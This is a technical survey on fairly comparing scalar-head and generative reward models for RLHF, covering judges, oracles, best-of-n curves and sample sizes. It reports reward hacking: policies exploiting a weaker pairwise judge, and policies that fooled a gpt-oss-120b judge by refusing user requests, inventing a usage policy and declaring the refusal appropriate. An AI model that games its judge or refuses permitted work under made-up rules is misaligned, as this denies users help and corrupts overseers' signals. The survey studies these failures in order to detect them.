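If a reward helps a policy learn the judge's preferences more efficiently, the policy will also learn the judge's mistakes more efficiently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* while trying to stop a policy from exploiting a weaker judge. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. In the baseline, the judge read one solution several times, and the reward was the share of times it judged the solution correct. In the pairwise version, the judge read two solutions, and the one it chose as better received a reward of 1 while the other received 0.

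Kenton and colleagues had hoped that an incorrect solution would be less likely to fool the judge when shown beside a correct one. Instead, the policy exploited the pairwise judge faster than it exploited a baseline with the same total number of judgements. They report that the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness.

Forced choices make this kind of failure likely. If both solutions are wrong, a judge that reads them separately can reject both, but a judge that must choose will reward one of them, probably the more persuasive. If both are right, it will reward the one that is better presented. Rewards based on counting wins have the same problem, because every comparison has a winner. It might help to allow ties, or to combine the comparison with a separate check that the answer is acceptable.

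This was a preliminary experiment without held-out problems, so it is weaker evidence than the paper's main results. Its result also seems to conflict with the *RRC* experiments, where counted wins raised accuracy on MATH-500, which has known answers. The two sets of experiments used different judges and different ways of choosing a final policy. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the best validation score from a separate evaluator. If their policies began to exploit the judge later in training, this rule would have hidden it. Publishing every checkpoint's scores would show whether counted wins delay exploitation or only lead to a higher peak before it begins.

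## How to design a fair comparison

Nearly every experiment comparing types of reward model has changed several things at once. The table shows what the main experiments kept the same across models and what they let vary.

| Experiment | Models compared | Backbone | Training data | Loss | Answers per input | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues | scalar head, answer-only judge, reasoning judge | same | same pairs | different | one or two | unequal, up to 32 arguments |
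| Wang and colleagues, GRAM | scalar head, answer-only judge | same | same pairs | same form | one or two | unequal, judge reads longer inputs |
| Razin and colleagues | scalar head, "Yes" judge | same | same pairs | different | one | equal |
| Wu and colleagues, two-mode judge | answer-only, reasoning | same weights | same pairs | one model, trained in stages | two | unequal |
| Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b oracle | answer-only, reasoning | same family | same scores, but most reasoning judges also saw the oracle's reasoning | different | one, or two in a side test | unequal |
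| Raychev and colleagues | answer-only, reasoning | same | same labels | different | two | unequal |
| Wang and colleagues, *RRC* | scalar head, reasoning judge | same | same labels, but the judge also saw explanations | different | one or two | unequal |
| Zhou and Li | existing scalar-head models, prompted judges | different | different | different | one or four | unequal |

Two of these experiments come close to isolating a single difference. Razin and colleagues changed the loss and how the model outputs its reward, but little else. Wu and colleagues changed whether the judge reasoned before judging, which also changed the amount of inference compute. None of the experiments isolates the effect of showing the model two answers together.

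### The rest of the pipeline

If a comparison trains policies, everything outside the reward model should stay fixed too. In *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, the four training conditions use the same prompts, starting policy, GRPO settings and generation budget, so only the reward model differs. The evaluators that grade the finished policies are independent of the reward models.

The four conditions also convert verdicts into rewards in the same way. The judge runs a tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses. An answer that finishes in place ρ out of K then gets the reward

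r = 1 − (ρ − 1)/(K − 1)

With eight answers, the top-ranked answer gets a score of 1, the second about 0.86 and the last 0. All the reward models in *EnGRICH* are generative, but the same formula would work for a scalar head's ranking. The *RRC* experiments lack this comparison between generative models and scalar heads.

Both reward models should share a backbone with each other and with the policy. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, reward models built from a different starting point than the policy often failed to improve it, even if they were among the best on RewardBench 2. Comparing a scalar head from one model family with a judge from the policy's own family would therefore be unfair. The size of the reward model also matters. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making answers longer, while lengths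 stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Identical training settings can favour one type of model, so it is better to give each type the same number of trial runs and keep its best settings. Researchers should choose those settings on held-out pairs from the training source, because choosing them on the unfamiliar pairs would tune the models to the data meant to test generalisation.

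### How well accuracy predicts training results

Accuracy on fixed pairs is cheap to measure, so it matters how much it reveals about the policies that a reward model will train. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten scalar-head models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the oracle, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

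[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

J is the average oracle score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* the policy optimised directly against the oracle. If π₀, π and π* score 2, 5 and 6, optimising against the proxy has achieved three quarters of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The correlations would probably be lower across reward model formats, because the ten models tested shared a backbone, head type and loss, and differed mainly in label noise.

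Accuracy would be enough if a proxy's errors were independent noise, with both errors and true scores normally distributed. The share d of the proxy's gain that is real would then depend only on its accuracy a. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

d = sin²(π(a − ½))

Here π is the number 3.14, not a policy. An accuracy of 75 per cent gives d = 0.5, and 90 per cent gives about 0.9. The real models did not all follow this curve. With one oracle, scores hardly fell as n grew. With another, they fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Systematic errors, which a policy can exploit, are a likely reason.

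In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with a more varied set of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in oracle score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their theory helps to explain why. Policy-gradient training makes an answer more probable when its reward is above the policy's current average and less probable when it is below. If the average is 5 and a reward model wrongly gives a bad answer 3 and a better one 2, training makes both less probable, so the mistake may do no harm. But if it gives the bad answer 8, the policy learns to produce it. Some errors even help. For example, too low a reward for a mediocre answer that the policy already writes often can stop the policy from settling on it.

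Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly. A reward model's harm-aware accuracy also changes with the policy, so a fair comparison needs at least two or three starting policies.

The best evidence from human readers comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, each time on pairs chosen by a different reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model.

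Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best single predictor of those votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Using accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a single weak subject. With only nine models, however, the 95 per cent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. None of the nine was a generative judge, and the policies were trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit its reward model than PPO does.

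Raychev and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2025) as evidence that accuracy can be a poor guide to training results. Static tests are best used to screen out weak models. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores were a rough guide to PPO results among low-scoring reward models, but that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results.

Better static tests exist for generative judges. *R-Align* (2026) compares both a judge's verdict and its rationale with a reference. On the HelpSteer3 preference data, the resulting score correlated at 0.947 with results after RLHF, while verdict accuracy alone predicted them weakly. But a scalar head writes no rationale, so this score can't be used to compare the two types.

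### Asking for the best of several answers

A best-of-n test can include both generative and discriminative reward models. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,197 prompts from real users, had 14 language models answer them, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers. Each item in the best-of-n test has one winner and several losers. A reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser, as it must to select the winner in best-of-n sampling. Zhou and colleagues report that this test predicts best-of-n results on other benchmarks better than their pairwise test does.

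The best-of-n test also separates models that score about the same on pairs. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o chose correctly on 81.5 per cent of pairs and the scalar-head model Eurus-RM-7B on 81.8 per cent. In the best-of-n test, GPT-4o scored 63.9 per cent and Eurus-RM-7B scored 67.9 per cent.

Most of the leaderboard compares models of very different sizes, but one closer match is between Skywork's scalar-head model and its generative critic, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. On helpfulness, the scalar-head model scored 78.1 per cent on pairs and 62.7 per cent in the best-of-n test, while the critic scored 72.5 and 60.0 per cent. The two models may have been trained on different data. The critic's harmlessness results are unreliable because its pairwise and best-of-n scores are identical to three decimal places, even though the best-of-n test is harder.

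GPT-4 also labelled the data on which GPT-4o came first overall. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on about 75 per cent of the helpfulness pairs and 78 per cent of the harmlessness pairs, so GPT-4o's lead could partly reflect preferences that the two OpenAI models share.

Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of answers, a test with more answers per prompt usually predicted policy results better than one with more prompts. PPO results depended more on how well a proxy separated the best answers from middling ones, while best-of-n results depended more on how well it separated middling answers from poor ones. A test meant to predict reinforcement learning results should therefore include many close comparisons between good answers.

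### Asking about disagreements

When two reward models agree on a pair, a label for that pair reveals nothing about which model is more accurate. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore spend their labels on disagreements. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculate, for each pair of answers,

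|[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|

where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores of the two models. For example, if one model prefers the first answer by 0.6 and the other prefers the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. An oracle, Claude Sonnet 4, judges the ten pairs with the largest discrepancies, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results of all the contests into a ranking. Ten reward models make 45 contests, so the whole ranking took 450 judgements.

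The ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 per cent on RewardBench 2 but came last here, and the oracle agreed with it on only 24.9 per cent of its contested pairs. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model came first, with 91.6 per cent. A DeBERTa model from 2023 finished above two of the three V2 models.

These percentages cover only the pairs on which the models disagree most, so they are not ordinary accuracies. The rescaling could also distort the ranking. If a model gives one answer a very low score, rescaling squeezes all its other scores together. The largest discrepancies are then mostly pairs on which the other model is very confident, which favours that model because models are more likely to be right when they are confident. The ranking was stable over five runs with new prompts and answers, so chance is unlikely to explain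 it, but the rescaling still could.

All ten models give a single answer a numerical score, so the competition does not test generative judges. Adding them would require a different way to select pairs, since a judge may return only "A" or "B". Researchers could draw at random from all the pairs on which a scalar head and a judge pick different answers. Suppose they disagree on 20 of every 100 pairs, and one is right on 11 of these and the other on 9. The first is 2 percentage points more accurate overall. Only the 20 disagreements need labels, and random selection avoids favouring models with widely spread scores.

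### Oracles and human checks

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that if the same signal is used to train and evaluate a reward model, the failures of training and evaluation will be correlated. The same problem arises when the oracle is only similar to one of the reward models being compared. In the GRAM experiments, the proxy was nearly identical to one of the models selecting responses, and in two studies of reasoning judges, the winning models had the same format as the oracle.

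Using several oracles helps if they learn from different preference collections, come from different model families and have different formats. A suitable set might be a scalar head trained on human votes, an answer-only judge from a second family and a reasoning judge from a third. None of them should supply labels or reasoning to the reward models under test. Researchers should report each oracle's results separately, because an average would hide a ranking that reverses from one oracle to another.

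Luo and colleagues had three language models and three human researchers judge 200 contested pairs. The language models agreed with one another on at least 94.5 per cent of the pairs and with the human majority on at least 92.5 per cent, but no policy had been trained to score well with these judges.

Answers can look very different after such training. When the policies of Liu and colleagues deceived gpt-oss-120b, they typically refused the user's request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declared the refusal appropriate. Anyone who read a few of these answers would have seen the problem.

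People should read a random sample of answers from each optimised policy, including its final checkpoint, without knowing which reward model trained it. A small sample can be enough to notice exploitation of the reward model. If a fault affects a share f of the answers, the chance of missing it in n answers is (1 − f)^n, so reading 59 answers gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 20. Finding out which of two policies people prefer takes many more answers.

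### Whole curves, with peaks and final scores

A comparison at a single training step can favour either reward model, depending on the step. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the policy optimised with the trained 4B reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating than the policy optimised with the untrained judge, but at step 460 the first was rated 501 and the second 542.

The peak score is what a developer could get by stopping at the right moment, and the final score is what they get without a reliable signal to stop. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* measures both on its best-of-n curves, which run to 32 answers. Many reward models passed their peak even within that range on a set of programming problems. To keep luck from inflating the reported peak, researchers can choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

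For best-of-n, the fair comparison is at equal n, with the same candidates for every reward model. One pool of N answers is enough to estimate the whole curve. Number the answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Answer i is the best of a random group of n only if the other n − 1 come from the i − 1 answers below it, which has probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's oracle score by this probability gives the expected score for best-of-n. With a pool of four and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The calculation needs only an order, so it works for a judge's ranking as well as for scalar scores.

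For reinforcement learning, researchers should plot oracle scores against both training steps and KL divergence from the starting policy. Two policies at the same step may have moved very different distances from where they started, so a reward model that merely slows training can look resistant to overoptimisation. Equal KL is useful for comparing policies trained with one algorithm, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

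### Equal inference budgets

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar head with a reasoning judge at equal inference budgets on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the candidate solutions. The discriminative verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar-head model trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, and the generative verifier was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons about each solution before judging it.

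| Cost for 32 candidates | Arithmetic operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring with the scalar head | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.66 seconds |
| Checking once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10^16 | not reported |
| Checking twice with Heimdall | about 6.2 × 10^16 | 3,424 seconds |

Choosing the solution that the scalar head scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8 per cent accuracy, less than the 66.6 per cent from taking the most common final answer with no verifier. Combining the two methods gave the best result, 69.1 per cent. The combined method averages the scalar scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and penalises answers that few solutions reach.

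With the compute for both writing and checking solutions included, the combined method beat Heimdall by 6.1 points at 5 × 10^15 operations and by 2.5 points at 10^16. Heimdall overtook it at about 2.2 × 10^16 operations, or 22.5 minutes, when checking each solution twice. That much compute allows about 34 candidates with the scalar-head method and about 9 with Heimdall. When Heimdall checked each solution only once, it did not overtake the combined method within the 128 candidates tested.

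These crossover points don't show that scalar heads are more efficient in general, because the scalar verifier was 21 times smaller than Heimdall. If compute grows in proportion to size, a 32-billion-parameter scalar head would need about 9 × 10^15 operations for 32 candidates, and Heimdall would need three or four times as many, instead of 76 times. The combined method also relies on counting identical final answers, which is impossible for stories or advice.

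A fair comparison should also count the compute used in policy training. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on four machines with eight GPUs each and ran its reasoning judge on another four. Results could be reported at equal training steps and at equal total compute. To equalise total compute, the scalar head could have a larger backbone, or its policy could sample more answers per prompt.

### How many comparisons are enough

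If two policies are equally good, each should win half of their direct comparisons. Suppose one really wins 55 per cent. The number of comparisons needed to detect this is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.55. The value 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as 80 per cent power. The two terms in the numerator are 0.98 and 0.42. Their sum divided by 0.05 is about 28, so n is about 780. A true win rate of 60 per cent needs only about 190 comparisons, but 52 per cent needs about 4,900.

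A win rate of 55 per cent is a realistic effect size to plan for. The best policy in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* led its starting model by 38 rating points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 55 per cent. With only 80 comparisons, the check by Raychev and colleagues had about a one-in-seven chance of detecting an advantage of that size, so its inconclusive result is unsurprising.

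Comparing two policies directly also takes fewer judgements than comparing each with a baseline system. Detecting a 5-point difference between two independent win rates near 50 per cent takes about 1,570 comparisons per policy.

All these figures assume independent comparisons. Comparisons on the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that suits one policy tends to suit it every time. If each prompt supplies m comparisons with correlation c, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With five comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 780 to about 1,720, so fewer are needed if each uses a different prompt.

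More comparisons can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose repeated runs with the same kind of reward model produce win rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one run of each kind then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, even with unlimited comparisons. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their average win rates drops to 1.9 points. The runs should repeat the training of both the reward model and the policy, since both add random variation.

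### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors under study. Three factors matter here: whether the reward comes from a scalar head or a label token, whether the model takes one answer or two as input, and whether it generates reasoning before its verdict. The eight resulting types of reward model can all use the same backbone, labelled pairs and loss.

The shared loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin in favour of the preferred answer. Without reasoning, the four margins are:

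| Answers in the input | Scalar head | Label token |
|---|---|---|
| one | u·h₁ − u·h₂ | (U_Yes − U_No)·h₁ − (U_Yes − U_No)·h₂ |
| two | u·h₁₂ | (U_A − U_B)·h₁₂ |

Here h₁ and h₂ are the final hidden states after the model reads the preferred and rejected answers separately, and h₁₂ is the state after it reads both, preferred answer first. In half of the two-answer examples, the rejected answer comes first instead and the sign of the margin is flipped. As before, u starts from random weights and each U comes from the pretrained output layer. The columns therefore differ only in the starting point of the vector that turns a hidden state into a reward.

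For the four models with reasoning, the untrained backbone can write an argument about each input without seeing the label. The scalar head and the label token then receive the same arguments. This keeps the loss equal and gives no model access to an oracle's reasoning, but it doesn't show how much it could help to train the reasoning itself. Measuring that requires a second experiment in which both readouts use arguments from the same trained judge.

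All eight types should use the rank-based reward from *EnGRICH*. Five training runs of each type make 40 reward models. Each factor splits them into two groups of 20, so every run contributes to the estimates for all three factors. If runs of the same type again vary by 3 points, the standard error for each factor is just under 1 point. Researchers should repeat the experiment with a narrow training set, such as mathematics alone, because label tokens may offer more protection there.

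| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Label tokens do better with either input | The pretrained output layer helps. Developers could start a scalar head from the same weights instead of random ones. |
| Reading two answers helps both readouts | The generative lead in the GRAM experiments came at least partly from comparing answers, and a scalar head can share it. |
| Reasoning helps both readouts, and still wins at equal compute | Reasoning is worth its cost, but it doesn't require a verdict in tokens. |
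| Reasoning helps only label tokens | The benefit depends on expressing the verdict as text, which would be a real advantage of generative models. |
| A factor helps on fixed pairs but not in policy training | It improves evaluation without making a better training signal, or the policy learns to exploit it. |
| The winner changes with the oracle | Neither design is better in general, and the choice depends on whose preferences matter. |
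| No factor has a clear effect | The earlier gaps probably came from training recipes, data or chance. |

The factors may also interact. Reading two answers together might help a model that gives its verdict immediately but not one that reasons first. The average effect of two-answer input would then describe neither model well, so researchers should publish all eight results as well as the three average effects.

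It makes sense to start with the four types without reasoning, because they need no written arguments and cover both remaining explanations of the GRAM gap. Researchers can test them on fixed pairs and with best-of-n before training any policies. If the two-answer scalar head does as well as the two-answer judge on unfamiliar pairs and under every oracle, the next step is to train policies with both and see whether the two still perform equally well.
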